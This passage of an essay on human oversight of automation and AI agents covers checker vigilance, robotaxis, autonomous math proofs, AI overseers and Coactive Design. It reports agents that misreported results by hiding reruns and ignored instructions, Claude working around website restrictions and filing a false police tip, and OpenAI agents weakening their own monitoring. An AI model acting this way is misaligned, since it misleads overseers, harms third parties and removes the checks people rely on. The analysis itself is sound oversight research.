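The share of errors that a person misses may also rise as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Errors per year | Share missed | Errors that get through |
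|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 100% | 12 |

A checker who sees an error every other day has a reason to keep looking. After 9,999 correct actions in a row, it's natural to expect the next one to be correct too. If a checker who used to miss 10% of errors stops looking altogether once the system becomes ten times as reliable, just as many errors get through as before. These percentages are invented, and the share missed may not rise this much. But a manager who assumes it will stay at 10% could wrongly expect a tenfold drop in the number of errors that get through.

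Checking can also do harm. A checker who wrongly reverses one correct action in 1,000 would add about 120 errors a year, ten times as many as the system made. Bainbridge made this point about asking people to check a computer that is better than they are.

The errors a checker misses are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. One solution is to plant known errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people awake, because people would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of this loss of trust if the checker learns right after each one that it was a test. They also show the manager whether the checker is still looking.

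### Taking the person out

One remedy is to stop requiring constant human supervision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes gradually improving a driver-assistance system into full autonomy as a "false summit". In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Electrek interprets this as an attack on Tesla, which Waymo doesn't name.

Waymo argues that a system develops fully only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because people can smooth over difficult situations without realising it. For example, if a supervising driver brakes early, the engineers may never learn what the software would have done. Bainbridge gives an independent reason for the same conclusion: a half-automated car leaves the driver with a job that people do badly.

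The Uber crash supports this remedy. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, better software would have done more than any alert to the operator. Waymo's safety record is good evidence that a car can be very safe with nobody at the wheel.

Tesla now runs driverless Cybercabs in Texas, which weakens the case that driver assistance cannot lead to driverless cars. Waymo has gone back to putting specialists behind the wheel for its freeway tests.

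An empty driver's seat also means nobody on board can correct a mistake. When Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring, a human driver would probably have seen the cones if they were paying attention.

Robotaxi companies have also moved part of the supervision to remote agents, so step 5 of Bainbridge's argument still applies. A plant operator might take half an hour to get a feel for the process, but a Waymo agent has a few seconds to understand a street they have never seen. Letting the agent rewind the video is sensible, but they still join in the middle of a situation, often just when it has become confusing.

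### Keeping the person involved

The opposite remedy is to give the person more to do and better information to do it with. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the problem with automation was poor feedback, not too much automation. A human copilot who had to push harder and harder to keep an aircraft level would mention it. An autopilot might correct for the same problem without alerting the pilot until it reached its limit, and then hand over an aircraft already in trouble.

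Mindell's examples of engineers putting human controls back into their systems support the same view. PIARC's guidance *Automation and Human Factors* likewise advises road engineers to avoid automating so much that users get bored.

Air France 447 gives this remedy some support. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the BEA's director and his team blamed problems between the pilots and the machine for an extremely confusing situation. But the cockpit had plenty of feedback, and some of it was misleading. More alarms would probably have made things worse, so designers have to test signals in the kinds of failures where people will need them.

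The meta-analysis found no evidence that clear displays helped people after a failure, though it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit. The evidence is stronger for letting people keep some of the decisions, but this worsens performance when nothing fails. That loss may be too great if the machine is much better than the person.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. The computer might also have to work in a way that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

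The choice between the two remedies depends largely on how quickly a failure does harm and whether the machine can stop safely. Bainbridge argues that if a failure does damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that the system should not be built if that response can't be made reliable enough. A robotaxi has to brake for a pedestrian by itself, but once it has stopped somewhere safe, a person can take a few minutes to decide what to do next. An airliner over the Atlantic cannot stop, so as long as its autopilot can hand control back to the pilots, they need regular practice at flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

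## How far AI agents work without people

A software agent is easier to leave unsupervised than a car or an airliner, because many of its mistakes waste only computing time. The best evidence that agents can work without people comes from mathematics, where a wrong idea hurts nobody and a computer can check a finished proof.

### Three mathematical results

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The problem is to determine whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. The exponent in Claude's algorithm grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis.

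Anthropic reports in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with "no human input", using 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. This is about as strong as a claim of full autonomy gets, and it seems fair for the discovery, which is all it covers. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the company did not say in its provenance statement who chose the problem.

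OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. They proved that a smoothly moving fluid, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours, but people did quite a lot during those hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

1. Staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had fallen. They set agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
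2. They gave different groups different versions of the question, so that some looked for a proof and others for a disproof.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available.
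5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance.

Quanta Magazine described the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which is about right. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. That is close to what Claude used for the 3-SAT algorithm, so each agent may not have worked any longer or more independently than Claude did. The extra human work went into directing a very large group of agents.

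Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested how far Claude could get in rewriting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995. Dozens of agents finished the Lean version in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking for one theorem to be "done soon".

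The eleven-day figure excludes some of the human help. In earlier attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. People wrote almost none of the proof, but the team got the project moving again by switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maps which theorems depend on which.

| Question | 3-SAT | Navier–Stokes | Fermat |
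|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Not stated | OpenAI staff | Tianyi Peng |
| What people did during the work | Nothing, for the core algorithm | Moved agents and shared ideas between groups | Set occasional priorities |
| Who wrote the formal proof | Claude models | GPT-6 Astra, in 17 more hours | Claude agents |
| What checked its steps | Lean | Lean | Lean |

### What a computer can check

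Agents can work alone for longer if their mistakes do little harm and something other than a person catches them. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound instead of a proof, according to Anthropic. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, so nobody had to read through the failures. Anthropic says Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result.

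An automatic checker can reduce the time people spend reviewing an agent's work. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and an agent makes 500 attempts. The chance of at least one success is over 99%, but a person who needs an hour to read each attempt would take 500 hours to read them all. With a perfect automatic checker, that person would read only the five or so attempts that pass.

If the checker also passes 2% of the failures, about ten wrong attempts get through along with the five correct ones, so two-thirds of what passes is wrong. The checker has to be better when successes are rarer.

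Programmers have a similar kind of checker in software tests. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines for $20,000 without active human intervention, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel. TeamDay's *Anthropic* quotes Carlini's explanation of why the tests mattered: "Claude will work autonomously to solve whatever problem I give it." The agents will work just as hard on the wrong problem if the tests reward it.

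Lean is close to a perfect checker of proofs, but it can't check whether a formal statement is the one its writer meant. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of someone who wants to prove that every prime above 2 is odd, but whose formal version also assumes that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean accepts the proof.

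This risk was tiny for Fermat because the goal was one line long and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The 3-SAT result needs more definitions, including what counts as a step of computation. AI models compared Anthropic's formal proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A volunteer, Totó Busnello, then read the formal statement by hand. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, used Claude to help check the step from the theoretical machine in the proof to an ordinary computer.

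OpenAI's model refuted the same hypothesis. Its Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than its paper does, but both algorithms are fast enough for the refutation. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers soon posted simpler proofs, which make the result easier to follow. Before trusting a Lean proof, a person must still read the statement it proves, which is short and takes far less work to read than the proof.

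### Work without a reliable checker

AI research often has no such checker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen.

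The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Without that adjustment, a generous score would be 35%. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

The models also overstated their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. When a score varies by chance, an agent that keeps only its best run can improve the score without improving the method, which is another example of the imperfect checker problem. A person then has to check every claim, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

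Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set an even less structured task. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders judged both of the agents' papers clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

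The way these agents failed matters for anyone who wants to leave one alone:

- They tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats.
- They spent less than half of the money for model use and finished with hours to spare, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.
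- They ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

A human supervisor would probably have caught several of these failures on the second day. But the sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models now outperform, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

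Later results are similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests for its researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work and could "not yet" automate that work. At the AI company Prime Intellect, agents with no internet access looked for ways to improve training and found nothing fundamentally new, though some models did much better than others.

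Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so these scores may soon be out of date. The need for a checker seems likely to last longer, because someone still has to find out whether a stronger model has written a better paper.

### How people supervise agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures the length of a "turn", the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

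Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, people are relying on them too little, as engineers did when they directed the early Mars rovers so closely. One of Anthropic's reasons is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But someone whose code might fail half the time has good reason to step in early. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's estimate isn't directly comparable to how long the model runs, since it measures how long a person would need for the task.

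New users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but they may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

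Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. An agent that asks at the right moment needs much less supervision, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, as with the Waymo cars that missed construction zones.

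Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did, so the estimates may leave out some human supervision.

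Human involvement may provide little oversight. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a figure that people approve 93% of an agent's requests. They may be clicking without reading, or those requests may have been fine. A company could test this by planting bad requests among the real ones and seeing whether people approve them.

These figures are nearly a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. The Decoder reports that by June 2026, Anthropic put people's share of directional decisions in the single digits. If that is right, agents already make most of the choices in some research. But the few that people still make may matter most, such as what to work on and when to give up.

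### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which probably limited the harm. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about two months. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

The tip was one of several unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and Anthropic's own use of the model. Anthropic disclosed the actions on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

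When a robotaxi stops in an intersection, people notice within minutes because it is in their way. A mistake in a web form submitted by an AI agent can go unnoticed, because the agent receives a confirmation and moves on, and the people who could spot the mistake may not know that an AI was involved. The software also detects no failure, so it does not start a fallback.

To recover, somebody then has to notice the action, work out from the logs what the agent did, tell whoever received the message, and correct any harm. Logs can make it easier to trace an agent's actions than a human employee's, but only if someone looks at them. Correcting the harm is often easy in programming, because developers keep earlier versions of their code, but a police inquiry can't be reversed that way.

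Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People imposed this fallback, as they did with Waymo's pause on freeway driving. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some agents had weakened their own monitoring, so a company needs some checks that its agents cannot change.

### Five roles for the user

Agents have their own ladder of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Here is how each might look if the job were to fix a fault in an online shop:

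| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the repair and asks the agent for pieces of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user which of two repairs would suit customers better |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, such as changing the live site |
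| 5 | Observer | The agent finds, repairs and releases everything itself, while the user can watch and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a company could run a very capable agent at level 1 or a poor one at level 5. Bradshaw and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between permission and ability.

They also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run in a particular setting. Testers could help determine that level by finding the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed often enough. This improves on older autonomy scales because it ties the level to a setting and to evidence.

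The roles are less clear in practice. Someone who approves every request without reading it is meant to be an approver but acts as a less attentive observer. A Claude Code user who approves everything in advance and then interrupts one turn in eleven switches between roles within an hour.

It also matters whether the level describes one agent or the whole project. Most of OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have worked at level 5, but staff shared so much of the planning that the Navier–Stokes project was closer to level 2. The levels also leave out people who aren't users. The Philadelphia police did not use Claude in any role, but they had to deal with the result.

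### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control people give up to an agent, the more can go wrong, including for safety, privacy and security. People give up the most control to a fully autonomous agent, which they define as one that can write and run its own code without limits set in advance. They think less autonomous agents can provide much of the benefit while people keep the ability to step in.

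One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning computers indicated that about 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the alarm against other warning systems and found that it was false.

Critics can object to the definition. Many useful agents now write and run code, including the 16 that built the compiler, and a ban that covered them would be hard to defend. A ban on only those agents with no limits at all may cover hardly any, since even the Navier–Stokes agents worked in isolation and under monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that limits fail, as they did when Claude acted on real websites. That reply is good for agents with internet access but weak for an agent that can only write proofs.

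The link between autonomy and risk is also weaker than Mitchell and colleagues' argument suggests. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores don't refute the argument, because people probably keep more control where more is at stake, which would produce the same pattern even if autonomy made every task riskier. Testing the claim would require comparing the same task at different levels of autonomy.

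Another objection is that human control may not achieve much, because people are bad at watching for rare errors. The missile example helps to show when it does. The people in 1980 had an independent source to check against and a decision serious enough to hold their attention. Someone approving the hundredth file edit of the afternoon has neither. The example therefore supports requiring human approval before rare, serious and irreversible actions much better than requiring it for everything.

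Mitchell and colleagues' argument therefore seems right about some agents and wrong about others. Requiring a person to approve each step of the 3-SAT discovery would have slowed it down and protected nobody. For an agent that can move money, contact the police or change a hospital's records, the need for oversight depends on how much harm it could do in an hour when nobody is watching. If it could do a lot, full autonomy is a bad idea even for a very capable agent, at least until people have good evidence that it rarely goes wrong.

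### AI overseers

Another AI could perhaps supervise an agent in place of a person. Claude Code normally asks a person before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a classifier first reviews each action and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting files in bulk. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the classifier would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

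Whether an 11% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often agents try something harmful. If they do so once in 10,000 actions, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would face 100 harmful attempts daily, of which 11 would get through. A person could not review a million actions a day, so the company's realistic alternatives are a better overseer or agents with less access.

A second overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent overseers that each miss 11% would both miss about 1.2%, or roughly one attempt a day in this example. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss nearly the same eleven attempts. Willison worries most about malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, and text that misleads the agent might well mislead a similar overseer. A model from another company, or a simple program that always blocks certain actions,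 would be less likely to fail in the same way. In the 3-SAT case, copies of the same models wrote and reviewed the formal proof, but Lean checked it independently.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human graders later raised. The reviewers never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds, but the agents failed to fix the faults. An AI reviewer with the authority to halt the project might have saved several days of computing. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and a fair test would have to include good papers. METR's results are less encouraging because models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

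AI overseers will probably take over most routine checking, because they read faster than people and don't get bored. People would still have to decide which actions an overseer should block and how many false alarms are tolerable, since users may switch off an overseer that interrupts too often. People would also need to test it regularly with harmful requests for which they already know the correct response. When a false tip to the police gets past the overseer, someone at the company has to call them and explain.

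## How to design machines that work with people

A company that chooses which questions its robotaxis send to a human agent, or which actions an AI agent needs approval for, is dividing a job between people and machines. The best-known method is to give each task to whichever does it better. It dates from 1951, when a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of each. According to the report, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from examples and using judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing several things at once.

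Some entries in the Fitts list are out of date, since computers now store far more than people can remember and often recognise patterns better. But even a corrected list would leave out coordination. Suppose a person has to recognise a door handle and a robot has to grip it. The person still needs a way to show the robot where the handle is, and somebody has to notice if the grip slips. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes three organisation theorists who remarked that if one takes the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated".

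Later engineers let the division of tasks change during the job. Johnson and colleagues had built such systems for years and found it hard to know what to change, when to change it, and how the change would affect everyone else's work.

### Joint activity

Another approach starts from how people coordinate. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) define "joint activity" as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. They argue that it has four requirements.

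People must first enter a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together. It may require them to put off their own short-term goals, and anyone who drops out has to let the others know. Drivers have a similar agreement about the rules of the road, and a driver who breaks it to rush somebody to hospital might switch on the hazard lights to warn others.

People must also be able to predict each other, because it is hard to plan your part of a job without knowing what the others will do. They must be able to direct each other as conditions change. They also need common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Maintaining it takes effort. During an army exercise that researchers observed, an important event appeared on a display shared by the whole staff. The brigade commander still called one staff member to check that they had seen it, because the display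 couldn't show who had noticed the change.

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg met almost none of these requirements, because its software gave the operator no useful warning that it was having trouble classifying her.

### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues turned the four requirements into ten challenges for designers. The first is to build a machine that can keep to the Basic Compact. For example, a robot with a failing arm should warn the people it works with before it drops something.

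Four more challenges are about mutual understanding. The machine has to keep track of what people intend, behave predictably, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret the signals people give. Flight management computers in airliners often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. These aims can conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt to it.

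Plans also have to change, which creates three challenges: people must be able to direct the machine, negotiate goals with it, and work out plans with it step by step. Planning software in 2004 typically took in goals and produced a complete plan, without allowing for changes along the way. One solution is a policy, a rule that people can change while the machine is running. If a delivery robot keeps getting stuck on ramps, its supervisor could ban it from ramps immediately, without waiting for new software.

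The last two challenges are to manage attention and to limit the effort spent on coordination. An autopilot that silently corrects for ice on a wing, much like the one in Norman's example, fails to direct the crew's attention to the ice. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late to help. Each message also takes somebody's time.

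### What language models have changed

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models already do better in some respects. A user can make a request in ordinary words, change it halfway through, and often get a sensible question back. Claude Code negotiates goals in a modest way when it stops to offer its user a choice between approaches. So interpreting signals, negotiating goals and planning together have all become easier, at least for work that people can describe in words.

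Progress on getting machines to reveal their status is more mixed. An AI agent can describe its work at any length, but the description may be incomplete, as GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up was in Epoch AI's test. Gaps in a fluent report can be harder to notice than an autopilot's silence, because a pilot can easily tell when the autopilot has reported nothing.

Agents are also easier to direct than they used to be, but they still don't follow instructions reliably. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ignored an explicit limit on the length of a paper, and Claude worked around restrictions on real websites.

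The Basic Compact seems to be the challenge furthest from being solved. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring removed signals that people relied on to supervise them. Agents also can't warn people about failures they haven't detected. Predictability may even have got worse, if Klein and colleagues are right that adaptable machines are harder to predict.

Most of this evidence comes from programming and research, so it may not carry over to robots or control rooms. Researchers also rarely measure coordination directly. In *Who Is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues point out that leading methods for human–AI teaming measure success only by whether the task gets done. A pair could score well because the person has learned to work around the machine.

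### Coactive Design

Klein and colleagues say what a machine should be able to do but not how to build it. Coactive Design is a method for turning those aims into engineering requirements. It starts by identifying who depends on whom and for what.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot can lift only 50 pounds and the box weighs more. A "soft" dependency is an opportunity to do the job better, such as by telling a colleague "watch your step." The researchers suspect that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones.

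Help can create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path also needs a way to control where the dog goes, a need that exists only because the dog is helping. A designer who adds a helpful feature therefore has to ask what else it will require.

The method groups these requirements under three headings:

- Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's condition and about what the other knows of the task and surroundings.
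- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning. Johnson and colleagues add that designers should aim for enough observability, predictability and directability, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

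A designer can accept all this without calling the machine a teammate. In the online discussion *Tools or Teammates?*, started by McCarthy (2023), Michael Rayo of Ohio State University saw dangers in both labels and recommended designing for joint activity instead.

The main instrument of Coactive Design is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into subtasks and considers different ways to share each one. In each version, one party performs the subtask and the others may support it. Colours show how well each party could do its part, but they have different meanings for performers and supporters:

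| Colour | For the performer | For the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Must help, or it won't get done |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

### A robot at a door

This illustrative table is for a humanoid robot that has to go through a closed door. A distant operator sees through the robot's cameras with a half-second delay. A dash means the performer cannot do the subtask at all, so there is nothing to support.

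| Subtask | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Choose where to stand | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Keep its balance | Green | Red | Red | – |
| Grip and turn the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Check the grip | Red | – | Orange | Orange |
| Push the door open | Green | Red | Red | – |
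| Get through the frame | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |

The robot has to balance by itself because a correction from the operator would arrive too late, so the engineers should put a lot of work into balance. The operator has to check the grip because the robot cannot. But the robot's hand hides the handle from the camera, so the robot must give the operator a view from another angle. Either the robot or the operator can control the gripping, but neither does it reliably, so it makes sense to support both methods and switch if one fails.

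The table can also show that the team can't do a job. If a strong spring held the door shut, the robot's rating for pushing it open might drop to orange. The operator's rating would still be red, so improving the screen or controls wouldn't get the robot through, and somebody would have to hold the door.

The designer then works out what each party needs in order to do its part:

| Subtask | What each must see | What each must predict | What each must command |
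|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Operator: video and a laser scan. Robot: the handle's marked position | Operator: when the robot will need help | Operator: mark the door and handle |
| Choose where to stand | Operator: the planned footsteps | Operator: the route, before the first step | Operator: move a footstep |
| Keep its balance | Operator: a warning of a likely fall | Operator: that the robot will freeze if it detects a problem | Operator: stop |
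| Grip and turn the handle | Operator: which positions the arm can reach | Operator: where the hand will end up | Operator: move the hand or try again |
| Check the grip | Operator: the hand from any side | Both: that the robot will wait for an answer | Robot: request a check. Operator: continue or retry |
| Push the door open | Operator: how far the door has moved | Operator: which way the robot will push | Operator: stop |
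| Get through the frame | Operator: both sides of the robot. Robot: any unexpected force | Operator: the next few steps | Operator: pause, correct a step and resume |

One feature can meet several of these needs. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) describes a virtual door that the operator drags into place over the camera picture, then clicks to send the robot through the real door. As errors build up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual door drifts away from the real one on the screen, so the operator can see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual door back.

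*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a rehearsal in which the padded cage around their robot's head caught on a door frame. The software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both of the robot's feet on the ground. The team found that stopping alone gave the operator enough time to step in.

The same analysis applies to a Waymo that fails to notice that a freeway lane is closed and so never asks for help. The table would show a remote agent as a useful supporter, since the agent might read the cones correctly, but the agent cannot see that the car needs help.

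The table covers only the subtasks listed in it, so it can't help with a situation nobody thought to include. Designers still have to devise the solution themselves, and Johnson and colleagues expect choosing the right features to remain "more of an art than a science".

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition from 2012 to 2015 for robots that could help after disasters. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, used Coactive Design for its entry.

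The first stage took place in simulation in 2013. Operators had a virtual humanoid cross mud and debris, attach a hose to a tap, and drive a car, with a delay of at least half a second. IHMC came first out of 26 teams with 52 of 60 points, while Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) scored 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as many as WPI's, so its lead over WPI did not come from falling less.

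The hose task shows how the method helped. IHMC first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview each step, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and writing a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps.

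The robot ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and only half finished without the operator stepping in. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures. The operator could also move the arm joint by joint. Such commands made up only about 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without them.

IHMC came second at the trials with real robots in December 2013, and second again among 23 teams at the finals in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three teams completed all eight.

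On the first day, IHMC's robot scored seven of eight points and fell twice. It fell on cinder blocks because the operators did not select the settings for a large downward step, and on the stairs because of rushing, a software bug and wobbling. On the second day, it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and the team won $1 million.

These results are good, but they don't show how much of the success came from Coactive Design, because nobody ran the same robot with the same operators and a different design. The scripting episode comes closest to this comparison, but the team didn't report success rates for the two earlier versions. The people who developed the method also helped run the entry and wrote the account of it.

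Other explanations are plausible. Boston Engineering (2022) reports that success in the challenge depended on a high level of technique and training, and IHMC's operators practised several times a day in the couple of weeks before the finals. Hardware also mattered. South Korea's KAIST won with a robot that could use either legs or wheels, a combination that Atkeson and colleagues found very successful on flat floors.

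Keeping people involved wasn't enough to win either. TRACLabs also kept its operator in the loop as much as possible, and it finished ninth at the finals. According to The Robot Report, Carnegie Mellon University's team, which finished third, used a method similar to IHMC's.

The competition also provides little evidence about full autonomy, because nobody entered a fully autonomous robot. Atkeson and colleagues found that the teams, especially the best ones using the same Atlas robot as IHMC, relied on automation in surprisingly similar ways. The robots handled balance and walking, while people usually pointed out objects and corrected footsteps.

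The top six teams all made serious operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues came to see operators as the source of both the robots' good performance and many of their failures.

### What coordination costs

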